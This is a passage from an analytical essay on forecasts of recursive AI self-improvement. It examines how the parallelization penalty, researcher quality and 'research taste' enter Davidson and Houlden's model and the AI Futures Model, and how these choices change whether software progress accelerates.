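Since r equals λ/β, anyone who fixes r from historical data and then chooses λ has also chosen β. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, explicitly calculates β this way. It divides a λ of 0.4 by historical returns (r) of 1.25 to get a β of 0.32, which measures how fast software improvements become harder to find. A λ of 0.8 would have given a β of 0.64.

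The reasoning behind the arithmetic is that past progress came largely from a growing workforce. If adding people was very inefficient and software still improved as fast as it did, the difficulty of finding new ideas can't have risen very quickly. More able researchers benefit from that slow rise without the inefficiency of adding people.

In the next table, r stays at 1 and quality is outside the exponent. The last column shows the case where half of each software doubling goes into copies and half into solo output.

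| λ | β implied by r = 1 | Pace with ten times the copies | Pace with ten times the solo output | Change in growth rate per software doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.3 times | 10 times | 7% faster |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 times | 10 times | 15% faster |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 10 times | 23% faster |

The harsher penalty (a lower λ) still reduces the immediate boost from extra copies when a large AI workforce first arrives, from 6.3 times to 2.5, but it strengthens the later acceleration as software improves. If quality were inside the exponent, a lower λ would shrink the initial jump without strengthening the later acceleration, and at r = 1 the growth rate would stay constant whatever the value of λ.

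All this depends on holding r fixed. In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden draw r and the penalty separately and let β adjust. They argue that the best evidence is about r, so a higher guess for λ should come with a higher guess for β. That is sensible unless someone has good independent evidence about β, in which case the surprising result would disappear. If β were known to be 0.6, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would cut r from 1 to 0.67, and each doubling of software would speed up growth by 7% instead of 15%.

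### Were past researchers equally able?

The acceleration conditions also assume that the researchers in the historical data stayed equally able while their numbers grew. The data can't confirm this. Whitfill and Wu take staff numbers at four AI companies from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from operations staff, and they treat all labour as equally good. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that this count can miss contributors from neighbouring fields or include too many people who didn't contribute, so the estimate of r could be too high or too low.

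If laboratories hired weaker people as they grew, headcount overstates the growth in research effort, which makes estimates of r too low. Greenblatt guesses that the number of people improving language models has roughly tripled each year, but that labour adjusted for quality has only doubled. If so, an r of 1 based on headcount would become about 1.6 after adjusting for quality.

Researchers could also have become more able, for example through better coding tools. Suppose their solo output doubled once for every five doublings in their number. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to more researchers would then have come from better researchers. With u and v at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the r that forecasters estimate from headcount would have to exceed 1.2 with quality inside the exponent and 1.0 with quality outside. If solo output instead halved once for every five doublings in number,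 the thresholds would be 0.8 and 0.5.

A forecast that exempts future gains in researchers' ability from the parallelization penalty must also exempt past gains. Counting past gains in full means that ideas must have been getting harder to find faster than the headcount figures suggest. A modest past improvement in ability can therefore cancel the advantage of the exemption, raising the threshold from 0.75 back to 1.

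Even the headcounts are uncertain enough to change the estimate of r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, r would be 1.6 with twofold staff growth and 1.0 with threefold growth. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period and probably produced some of the progress that forecasters credit to researchers. Chan and colleagues note that this would make r too high for a forecast in which computing power stops growing.

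### Does a better copy escape the penalty in full?

Tadepalli makes the opposite assumption about quality. In his model, an AI system that does a task outstandingly well is interchangeable with one that does it adequately at low cost, so better work on a task counts as efficiency and λ applies to it. In 56% of his simulations, efficiency grows fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If half of that efficiency growth were growth in solo output, and λ did not apply to quality, the threshold for r would fall to 0.75 at λ = 0.6. The share of simulations with self-sustaining acceleration would then rise to roughly 80%, assuming his results follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

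That probably overstates the effect, because he measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of reaching a fixed test score, which mostly reflects cheaper copies.

Putting quality outside the exponent would also matter if the penalty gets harsher as the workforce grows, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume. Suppose β is 0.5 and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 as the number of copies rises. Then r falls from 1.2 to 0.6. With quality inside the exponent, progress goes from accelerating to slowing down. With quality outside and half of each doubling going into solo output, progress still accelerates, though less than before.

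But even if more able researchers never duplicate each other's work, an increase in what each can produce alone may not speed up research by the same proportion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not Charles Jones, who introduced λ) models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, in which slow tasks delay the rest. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, making its machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. That share can't exceed one, and it falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory spends more of its budget on the tasks that still need people.

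Suppose machines can do 80% of the tasks, and the bottlenecks are fairly strong. When machines are only as cost-effective as people, they account for 80% of the budget, so a 1% improvement in their cost-effectiveness speeds up progress by 0.8%. When they are a hundred times as cost-effective, they account for 29% of the budget, and a further 1% improvement adds only 0.29%. The hundredfold improvement makes progress about 13 times as fast, and no further improvement in the machines could make it more than 25 times as fast as it was at the start.

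Parallel work doesn't cause this shortfall, because in Jones's model doubling the budget doubles the pace of progress, so there is no parallelization penalty. Cheaper machines run into the same limit as better ones. Bottlenecks therefore reduce what both more copies and better copies can add, and they don't justify applying λ to quality. If AI could do every task, Jones's limit would disappear, but research would still need experiments, and a more capable model doesn't automatically make those cheaper or faster.

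## The model that counts better AI researchers as extra copies

Better AI software can give a laboratory cheaper, faster or more able researchers, and a forecaster has to combine these gains. Davidson and Houlden convert all of them into copies. If a more able model speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the old one, they count the improvement as one doubling of software. This makes the forecast simple enough to fit in a few lines of code, but it also applies the parallelization penalty λ to every gain in quality. That is correct under their definition, which measures quality by the number of extra copies that would speed up research equally. Some of their figures, though, seem to measure the output of a researcher working alone, and applying λ to those understates the gain.

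### Cheaper copies as the common unit

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, introduces the method with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the laboratory can run the system at half the cost, so it runs two copies. If the next halving of the cost requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the three halvings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second halving requires only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. The systems in this model get cheaper but never better at research, so the laboratory only gains more of them.

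Eth and Davidson don't think real progress works that way, because they consider new capabilities much more important than lower costs. They point out that developers are generally more excited by a more capable model, such as GPT-4 after GPT-3.5, than by one that is mainly cheaper and faster, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

But they don't give capability its own variable. In the main text, a capability gain counts as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' total "cognitive output" as much as a doubling of efficiency would. In a footnote, they instead measure capability gains by their practical effect on research progress.

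These two definitions agree only if the parallelization exponent applies to researcher quality as well as to the number of researchers. If it applies only to the number, doubling every copy's output counts as one doubling of software under the first definition and more than one under the second.

With capability included, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

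### The equations

Davidson and Houlden's later model has three equations. Leaving out two constants that only set the units, they are:

pace of software progress = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = d × S

- **S** is the level of software, measured in copies as described above.
- **R** is research input, which combines labour (L) and the computing power available for experiments (C).
- **α** (alpha) is the importance of labour relative to computing power.
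- **a** and **d** are constants.

The third equation contains the assumption about quality. Once AI does all the research, labour rises in proportion to software, which includes every improvement in ability. The first equation then raises all of this labour to the power λ. The penalty also applies to computing power, but this doesn't affect the forecast because Davidson and Houlden hold it constant.

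Combining the equations shows that each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. At the central values, λ is 0.6, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. The product λα, written as p, is 0.3, and r, defined here as λα/β, is 1.2. In the previous section, r was λ/β, which didn't allow for computing power. As before, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

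The value of p determines how sharply progress accelerates or slows. In an earlier graph, Eth and Davidson ignored the parallelization penalty, which amounts to setting p to 1. Each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last if r is 3, and 135% as long if r is 0.7. With p at 0.3, the figures are 87% and 109%.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has a ceiling, and that each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount until it reaches zero there. Their central guess is that the ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away at the recent pace, which they convert into 44 doublings. r starts at 1.2, so it falls below 1 after about seven doublings, and progress slows from then on.

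They treat thinking speed less consistently. In the earlier example of 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, they applied λ only to the number of researchers and got a boost of about 15. Putting the same 900-fold increase in labour into the main equations gives 900^0.3, or 7.7. Getting 15 from those equations requires first converting the 30-fold gain in speed into 290 times as many copies. The definition of software requires this conversion, which matters just as much for gains in ability.

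### How r gets to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start with computer vision, the field with the best data, and adjust for how future AI research will differ.

| Step | Change | r after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more able models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other techniques improve models after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
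| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't keep moving to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its ceiling | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The starting point is already uncertain. It comes from the research group Epoch, which gave a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The computer vision estimate is also uncertain because it uses the number of human researchers, whose average ability may have changed.

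The second step converts capability into copies. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can use the same computing power to train a better model, which produces more per unit of computing spent running it. The model also takes √2 times less computing to run than it otherwise would, which adds another half a doubling of copies. Toy machine-learning experiments put the total at about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity put it at about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2.

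Without the doubling for capability, the same chain of adjustments would end at an r of 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. However, an appendix that considers only gains in running efficiency gives an r of about 1 to 2. By that estimate, more efficient copies might be enough for progress to accelerate, even if AI researchers never became more capable.

The fifth step, for fixed hardware, may need to be larger. Some algorithms may only become useful on bigger machines, and researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by comparing Epoch's estimate that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months with an OpenAI estimate of 16 months for a fixed level of performance.

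*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports a newer result from a competition to train the small language model NanoGPT as quickly as possible. With data and model size fixed, algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year, doubling about every 18 months. Using a doubling time of 18 months instead of 16 would lower the final r to about 1.1.

Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and other published results, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, compared with 14.4 for the full 22,000. If only gains that don't grow with scale continued on fixed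 hardware, the multiplier in the table would be at most 0.46 instead of 0.56, and the final r would be just under 1.

That is probably too pessimistic. A laboratory with a fixed but very large stock of hardware could still discover a design that makes better use of it. But the adjustment is based on a comparison between two estimates of image-recognition efficiency, and a modest change to the adjustment would move r across the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

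### Is a doubling of output worth only one doubling of copies?

Davidson and Houlden credit two doublings to more efficient training. Half a doubling comes from AI researchers needing less compute to run, which does mean more copies. The other 1.5 doublings are gains in output per unit of compute. Counting these as doublings of copies is right if the parallelization exponent applies to researchers' quality as well as their number, but wrong if a researcher's solo output is exempt from the penalty.

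The following correction isn't in their paper. Suppose that λ is 0.6 for the number of copies, and that the parallelization penalty doesn't apply to gains in each copy's solo output, though those gains still need computing power for experiments. Doubling every copy's solo output then multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Doubling the number of copies multiplies it by only 2^0.3, or 1.23. It takes 1/0.6, or 1.67, doublings of the number of copies to match one doubling of solo output.

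| Effect of doubling training efficiency | Davidson and Houlden | If solo output escapes λ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output, counted in doublings of copies | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper running, counted in doublings of copies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total multiplier for more able models | 2 | 3 |
| Final r | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The last row assumes that every later step changes r by the same proportion as before. With the larger r, software doubles about 29 times before progress starts to slow, instead of about seven times. But each doubling is a smaller improvement. Recent software progress, for example, would count as a doubling every two months instead of every three.

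In a single run of the model at its central values, with r at 1.2, the first year brings about 3.3 years' worth of progress at the recent rate. With r at 1.8, and with recent progress and the distance to the ceiling converted to the new units, it brings about 4.7 years' worth. The difference is substantial, but smaller than the effect of other uncertainties in the model. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial boost alone is 2 to 32.

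The correction depends on the assumption that the evidence measures solo output. This seems likely for the toy experiments if they tested one model at a time, since a model working alone can't duplicate others' work or wait for it. It is less clear for the human studies, because any that measure productivity by pay come closer to measuring headcount equivalents, which need no further conversion.

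Both figures come from the third part of Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report*, which uses "cognitive output" to mean progress per unit of time on software research. Taken literally, that definition supports the correction, because doubling output would double the pace of research, while it would take more than one doubling of copies to do the same.

The assumption that λ doesn't apply to solo output at all is harder to defend, because some of the gain probably comes from copies finishing more projects, and those projects can duplicate each other's results just as the work of extra copies can. If the exponent on solo output were 0.8, halfway between λ and 1, the multiplier for more able models would be 2.5 and the final r would be 1.5.

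### Can any number of copies replace a genius?

When Davidson and Houlden posted their paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised a more basic objection to converting ability into copies. The historical data cover only the effects of adding human researchers to a field, with no examples of researchers far more able than any human. A few months into a period of rapid progress, the best AI systems might make advances in a month that no number of people could match in that time.

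The reader gave the example of a person who could memorize and understand the entire internet. That person would approach research in a new way, and might find many ideas easy that everyone else had found nearly impossible. If each new generation of AI did the same, it would find new easy ideas. How quickly ideas became harder for human researchers would then be a poor guide to how quickly they became harder for AI.

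Davidson agreed that better researchers, rather than more or faster ones, would probably account for most of the progress. He defended the conversion by breaking a large gain in ability into small steps. Each step requires estimating only how many average people would speed up progress as much as one slightly better person, not how many would equal a super-genius.

Suppose that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) has the same effect as tripling their number, and that tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson then assumes that every further standard deviation multiplies the speed of progress by 1.5 again. After about six standard deviations, progress is more than ten times as fast. In the model, this is equivalent to having more than 700 times as many researchers, but this doesn't require assuming that 700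 average people could do a genius's work, because each step compares researchers only with slightly better ones.

Davidson acknowledged that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions. It converts gains in ability into extra copies, and it assumes that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there are. He hoped the two would "roughly cancel out", because most of the supposed copies are actually gains in ability.

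A harsher parallelization penalty makes each step in ability worth more copies but each copy worth less. These effects cancel exactly if ability is measured by its effect on the pace of research. In the example, a gain in ability counts as tripling the number of researchers, which makes research 1.5 times as fast and corresponds to an exponent of 0.37. If the exponent were only 0.2, the same gain would count as 7.6 times as many researchers, and 7.6^0.2 is again 1.5. Copies are just a way to measure ability, so the important question is whether each further step in ability really makes research 1.5 times as fast.

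The estimate of r departs from this procedure by counting each doubling of output per unit of computing as one doubling of copies, without first adjusting for how much that doubling speeds up research. The penalty then shrinks the gain, and no earlier step has enlarged it to compensate. If λ doesn't apply to solo output, nothing cancels the penalty, which is why the correction raises r to 1.8.

It also fails for actual copies. In the second step of the estimate, a quarter of each gain comes from reducing the compute needed to run the AI. If the same proportion holds throughout, 20 doublings of software include five doublings of the number of copies, which is a 32-fold increase. These copies would join a workforce already at least 30 times as large as the human one it replaced. If λ falls as a workforce grows, as it probably does, this part of the forecast is too optimistic.

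Assuming that every standard deviation is worth the same is also risky, because small errors compound. If each standard deviation makes progress 1.5 times as fast, six make it 11 times as fast. At 1.3 times each, the total is only about 5 times, and at 1.7 it is 24 times. Redwood Research estimates that ability rises by around one standard deviation for every tenfold increase in effective compute, based partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on exams with a known spread of human scores. Six standard deviations would therefore take about a million times as much effective compute. By then, AI would probably be well beyond the human range, and no one has measured how much a standard deviation speeds up progress there.

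Davidson thought the reader's argument gave a reason to expect larger steps above that range, because nobody competes with the world's most able researcher for the ideas only they can reach. He suggested looking for this effect among people by comparing the very best researcher with the tenth best. That comparison would be useful, but it would have to account for the greater resources and fame that the very best researchers tend to have.

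Davidson's reply therefore deals with the part of the objection about replacing a genius with a crowd. It leaves open whether greater ability makes more ideas easy to find, and the model has no separate variable for that.

Another reader objected to combining so many kinds of improvement in one number, and wanted the model to separate at least efficiency from quality. That reader also suspected that the estimates counted some factors twice. The allowance for techniques applied after training could do this, because those techniques also make models more capable. Separating copies from solo output would take little extra mathematics, since the acceleration condition with separate terms for each already does this. It is harder to find evidence on how much of past progress came from each.

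### A survey suggests a smaller gain from ability

In his reply to the first reader, Davidson calculated that, at the model's central values, ten times as much effective compute makes research about four times as fast. The model counts each doubling of effective compute as two doublings of the number of copies, so a tenfold increase is equivalent to 100 times as many copies, and 100^0.3 is 4.0.

He then estimated the same quantity from a survey of AI laboratory researchers for the forecast *AI 2027*. The survey answers suggest that a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median ones. Davidson and Houlden treat this gap as a thousandfold difference in rank. Redwood Research guesses that a million times as much effective compute would raise rank by a factor of 100 million, so a thousandfold gain would take about 180 times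 as much. If 180 times as much effective compute makes research 6.25 times as fast, ten times as much makes it about 2.2 times as fast.

Davidson called this a fairly big discrepancy and said he might have given too much weight to ability. His first answer was even lower, at 1.5, because he had used the gain from replacing a laboratory's actual staff with top researchers. That gain is only 2.5-fold, since the staff already includes some top researchers. Another participant in the discussion pointed out the error.

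Davidson also noticed that his calculation made doubling effective compute worth less than doubling the number of copies, which seemed wrong. The corrected figure narrowly removes this problem at p = 0.3, where doubling effective compute makes research 1.27 times as fast and doubling the number of copies makes it 1.23 times as fast.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the fourfold gain includes the effect of running AIs more efficiently, whereas the 2.2-fold gain comes only from higher rank. Redwood Research's estimate for ten times as much effective compute also includes three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. If λ applies only to the number of copies, the extra copies and speed together make research another 1.55 times as fast. This brings the total gain to about 3.4-fold, which is close to fourfold.

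The same arithmetic shows which value of r goes with each answer, holding the other steps fixed.

| Assumption about ten times as much effective compute | Research becomes faster by a factor of | Multiplier for more able models | Final r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey figure is the whole gain | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Extra copies and speed add to the survey figure | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden's central values | 4.0 | 2 | 1.2 |
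| Solo output escapes λ completely | 7.9 | 3 | 1.8 |

The last row is a problem for the correction. If the penalty doesn't apply to greater ability and the output figures are right, ten times as much effective compute should make research almost eight times as fast. That is more than twice what the survey suggests, even with extra copies and speed included. Either the gains in output are smaller than Davidson and Houlden assume, or greater output per copy speeds up a whole laboratory less than the correction implies.

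The survey improves on the evidence on output because respondents estimated the pace of research directly. The definition of software uses the same unit, so it doesn't matter whether quality belongs inside or outside the exponent. But the answers are guesses about laboratories that have never existed, and they cover only the range from median to top human researchers. Redwood Research's conversion from rank to effective compute is also speculative. If the gap in rank took 30 times as much effective compute instead of 180, each tenfold increase in effective compute would give a gain of about 3.5-fold from higher rank, or 5.4-fold with copies and speed included. r would then be about 1.5, halfway between the model's central value and the corrected one.

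## The model that counts research judgement as a separate multiplier

Davidson and Houlden convert greater ability into extra copies, so the parallelization penalty on copies applies to ability too. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives one kind of ability, research taste, its own variable in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In this model, taste multiplies everything else a laboratory does, and the parallelization penalty applies to coding labour but not to taste.

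In this section, taste means progress per experiment, with the median researcher at a leading AI company set to 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and the model's other authors consider taste a much more natural unit than parallel workers, and they expect better taste to be the main driver of any explosive growth in AI software.

### From coding labour to research effort

The model separates carrying out experiments from deciding which ones to run. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* had already made this distinction when it defined a "superhuman coder", an AI system that is far better than people at implementing experiments but not necessarily at thinking of them or setting priorities. In the later model, research has four steps:

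serial coding labour = (coding labour)^λ, with λ about 0.5

experiment throughput = a combination of serial coding labour and computing power

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

pace of software progress = research effort × S^(1−β)

Coding labour includes both people and AI systems. Taking its square root converts it into working speed, so quadrupling the number of coders has the same effect as doubling their speed. Throughput is roughly how much experimenting the laboratory does. Coding labour and computing power can partly substitute for each other, but if computing power is fixed, even unlimited coding labour can raise throughput only to a limit. S is the level of software, as before. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI systems' coding ability and taste.

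In this model, the penalty therefore applies to some kinds of researcher quality but not others. If AI systems become more efficient at a coding task, the model adds the gain to coding labour before applying the exponent λ, so the penalty applies to that gain. Taste is a separate multiplier outside the exponent, so doubling everyone's taste doubles the pace of progress.

This fits the earlier example of 50 researchers choosing among 100 ideas, where finishing more projects increased duplication but finishing projects of higher value didn't. However, the model probably discounts coding speed too heavily, because making programmers faster doesn't give them more colleagues to coordinate with.

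### How much taste varies

In the model, taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median taste. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53, and a researcher at the 95th percentile has about twice the median taste.

The evidence for this curve is thin. The authors surveyed 12 people and used the answers to check whether a standard deviation is worth as much near the top of the range as it is lower down. They compared the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect match, and the ratio was 1.01 if "top" means the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it means the best of 100. This result is reassuring about the shape of the curve, but it rests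 on guesses, and the authors warn against relying on it.

The 3.7 figure is also well below the 6.25 that Davidson took from the *AI 2027* survey, although respondents may have counted skills other than taste.

The model assumes that an AI system's taste improves by the same number of standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute. The authors estimated this rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, which assumes that taste would improve much as other skills had.

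In Lifland's median case, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplies taste by 1.8, a gain of about 1.35 standard deviations. Redwood Research estimated a gain of around one standard deviation for ability in general.

### Ten times the coding or twice the taste

Suppose a laboratory's computing power stays fixed, and it can have either ten times as much coding labour or twice as much taste. Doubling taste doubles the pace of research. Ten times the coding labour is worth 10^0.5, or 3.2, times the coding speed, but the gain in throughput is smaller because experiments still need computing power. The model's formula for throughput is

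throughput = (a × C^ρ + (1−a) × W^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- **W** is serial coding labour, as a multiple of today's.
- **C** is computing power for experiments, also as a multiple of today's and after its own discount for diminishing returns. Here it stays at 1.
- **ρ** (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. The median estimate is −0.155, which means they can do so only to a limited extent.
- **a** is the weight on computing power.

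The weight follows from a guess about how fast progress would be with unlimited coding labour. Lifland's 90% range for this limit is 2 to 201 times today's pace. The table uses both ends of the range and their geometric mean, about 20.

| Limit with unlimited coding labour | Pace with ten times the coding labour | Pace with twice the taste | Coding labour needed to match twice the taste |
|---|---|---|---|
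| 2 times | 1.1 times | 2 times | No amount is enough |
| 20 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | About 60 times |
| 201 times | 1.9 times | 2 times | About 13 times |

So doubling taste produces a larger gain than multiplying coding labour by ten across the whole range. This is partly because of the penalty and partly because computing power limits the gain from coding labour. In the middle row, setting λ to 1 would raise that gain to only 2.1 times.

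This also limits how much improved coordination could help. One reader of the model pointed out that AI systems might coordinate better than people, which would reduce the penalty. The authors agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have different penalties. But if λ were 0.7 for AI systems, ten times the coding labour would speed up research by a factor of only 1.7 in the middle row. The same reader suggested that very able AI researchers might also learn to run experiments with less computing power, which would loosen the tighter constraint.

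However, doubling taste means bringing everyone from the median to about the 95th percentile, and for AI systems it takes about 16 times as much effective compute in Lifland's median case. The example compares the value of the two gains without accounting for how hard each is to achieve.

### What averaging leaves out

In the model, a laboratory's research taste is the average taste of its researchers. Hiring a thousand more people with the same average taste leaves that average unchanged, so they help only through the coding they do. Adding one person from the 99.9th percentile to 999 median researchers raises the average by 0.3%.

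AI systems replace the people whose taste is worse than theirs. If an AI with median taste takes over from everyone in the bottom half, average taste rises by only about 12%. If AI with the taste of a 99.9th-percentile researcher takes over from nearly everyone, the average becomes about 3.4 times as high as it was at the start. (It isn't 3.7 times because the best people already pull the original average a little above the median.)

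The reader who raised the point about coordination also doubted that an average is the right measure, because the best 0.3% of researchers can set the direction for everyone else and so probably contribute much more than their share of the average. The authors replied that they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. They thought a more faithful version would be complicated, since it would need to track how much computing power each person or AI gets for experiments. They also acknowledged that the model leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other.

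Changing the averaging rule could matter a lot. If the best researcher's taste guided every experiment, AI systems with worse taste than that person would add nothing to the laboratory's taste, however many people they outperformed. Giving everyone the best researcher's taste would also add nothing, whereas under the averaging rule it would produce more than a threefold gain. But as soon as an AI surpassed the best researcher, the whole laboratory would benefit. Real laboratories are probably somewhere in between, since leaders choose the broad direction and leave many smaller choices to others.

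Treating taste as a pure multiplier also assumes that there are always enough good experiments to choose from. Suppose there are 100 possible experiments, with values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. A laboratory that picks at random gets an average value of 50.5 per experiment. One with perfect taste and time for ten experiments runs the best ten, which average 95.5, so its taste multiplies its output by 1.9. With time for 50 experiments, the multiplier falls to 1.5. With time for all 100, it falls to 1, and taste only makes the best results come sooner.

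In this example, taste loses value as throughput grows, which the model's multiplication doesn't allow for. Researchers with better taste may think of experiments that nobody else would have listed, which would restore some of the advantage. The example also assumes that somebody coordinates the choices, so that researchers with good taste don't all choose the best experiment.

### When better taste alone makes progress accelerate

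Suppose AI systems do all the research, while coding labour and computing power stay fixed. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Effective compute now rises only because software improves, so taste varies as S^m, and

growth rate of software ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The paper calls this a "taste-only singularity". The condition is the same as the earlier one for quality outside the exponent, when better software brings no extra copies. It doesn't include the exponent λ, but a forecaster still needs a value for λ to infer β from past workforce growth.

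In Lifland's median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so improvements in taste alone don't make progress accelerate. Taste doubles after about four doublings of software, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. If a λ of 0.5 also applied to taste, each doubling would take 1.7 times as long as the one before, and m would have to exceed 0.63 for progress to accelerate.

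Modest changes in the inputs would move the median case across the threshold. If the 99.9th-percentile researcher had 5.3 times the median's taste instead of 3.7, and nothing else changed, m would reach the threshold, β. Davidson's figure of 6.25 from the *AI 2027* survey would put m at about 0.35, above the threshold. If AI gained only one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, m would be 0.18, well below it.

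When Lifland's simulations drew the inputs from ranges instead of fixing them at their medians, taste alone produced accelerating progress in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs, progress accelerated at least as sharply as in the older *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

The full model also includes better coding and a growing supply of computing power, so the 38% isn't the probability that AI will advance quickly. With Lifland's parameters, the full model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised this to 60% after considering things the model leaves out, such as AI improving the production of hardware.

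The authors have since revised their inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which changes when the feedback loop might start but not how strong it is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Lifland's estimates of taste, partly because of a forthcoming test of AI research taste. It also gave estimates from Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, another author.

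The last column of the table is a rough calculation. It uses m = 0.248 for Lifland's earlier estimates and scales that value for the new ones, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Estimates | Taste at the top, relative to the median | Rate of AI improvement, in the model's units | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.25 |
| Lifland, revised | 4 | 2.3 | 0.29 |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 0.36 |
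| Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 | 0.38 |

With β at 0.315, better judgement alone would make progress accelerate under Halstead's and Kokotajlo's estimates of how fast AI acquires it, but not quite under Lifland's. So people using the same equations can disagree about whether better judgement is enough.

The same update lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress for another reason. A laboratory has to train a new model before better training methods can give it more capable AI researchers, and the earlier version left out the time this takes.

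### Small differences between brains

In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Kokotajlo gives a more general argument for expecting large gains. The very best human researchers seem to have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, depending on the field. Yet their brains are almost the same size, and they have similar genes and similar amounts of experience. If such small differences produce such a large difference in taste, human brains are probably nowhere near the limit of what is possible.

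Kokotajlo supports this by imagining a human population trillions of times larger. Some of those people would presumably have at least ten times the taste of today's best scientists, with brains that looked much the same. AI developers can also search more widely than human evolution did, by building systems that differ from a human brain by factors of up to a thousand in size, experience and other respects. Evolution has covered only a tiny part of that range, so it would be surprising if the best system in it were only ten times better than the best human.

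AI researchers could then work on improving their own taste. If the second doubling of taste takes less time than the first, the result is what Kokotajlo calls a "Tastularity". Even if it takes more time, better taste would add to the gains from speed, coordination and extra copies, and together these might be enough to accelerate progress.

The argument is good evidence that there is room for improvement above the human range. It is weaker evidence that m is greater than β, which depends on how much research each improvement takes. A small difference between two brains might be very hard to find and reproduce in an AI system.

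Kokotajlo's tenfold gap is also much larger than the model predicts. On the model's bell curve, a person with ten times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile would be 6.7 standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 100 billion. Kokotajlo's argument therefore holds only if exceptional researchers are far more common than the bell curve implies. The survey of 12 people found no sign of this, but it was too small to rule it out.

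Ryan Greenblatt replied that this amounts to a large gain in output per token in the formula described earlier. Having another way to improve AI researchers should also slow diminishing returns, because a developer can switch to whichever method is working best. Greenblatt suggested that doubling algorithmic efficiency might then multiply research labour by 2^1.3, or about 2.5, instead of 2. But he had no firm view of how much taste would contribute.

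He did suggest a way of training it. Developers could have AI systems predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than a person could practise on, and check the predictions against what happened. The systems could then skip experiments whose results they were already sure of and run the ones they were likely to learn most from.

Kokotajlo goes further and says that a researcher with enough taste wouldn't need new experiments, because the existing ones would reveal everything needed for the next design. *You can't skip exploration* argues instead that even the fastest and best reasoner in the world, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would have to run experiments to learn details that nobody yet knows. Better reasoning would help mainly by making the experiments more informative.

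The AI Futures Model is consistent with the objection on this point. In the model, research effort is taste times experiment throughput, so a laboratory that ran no experiments would make no progress, however good its taste.

### Old experience and untested extremes

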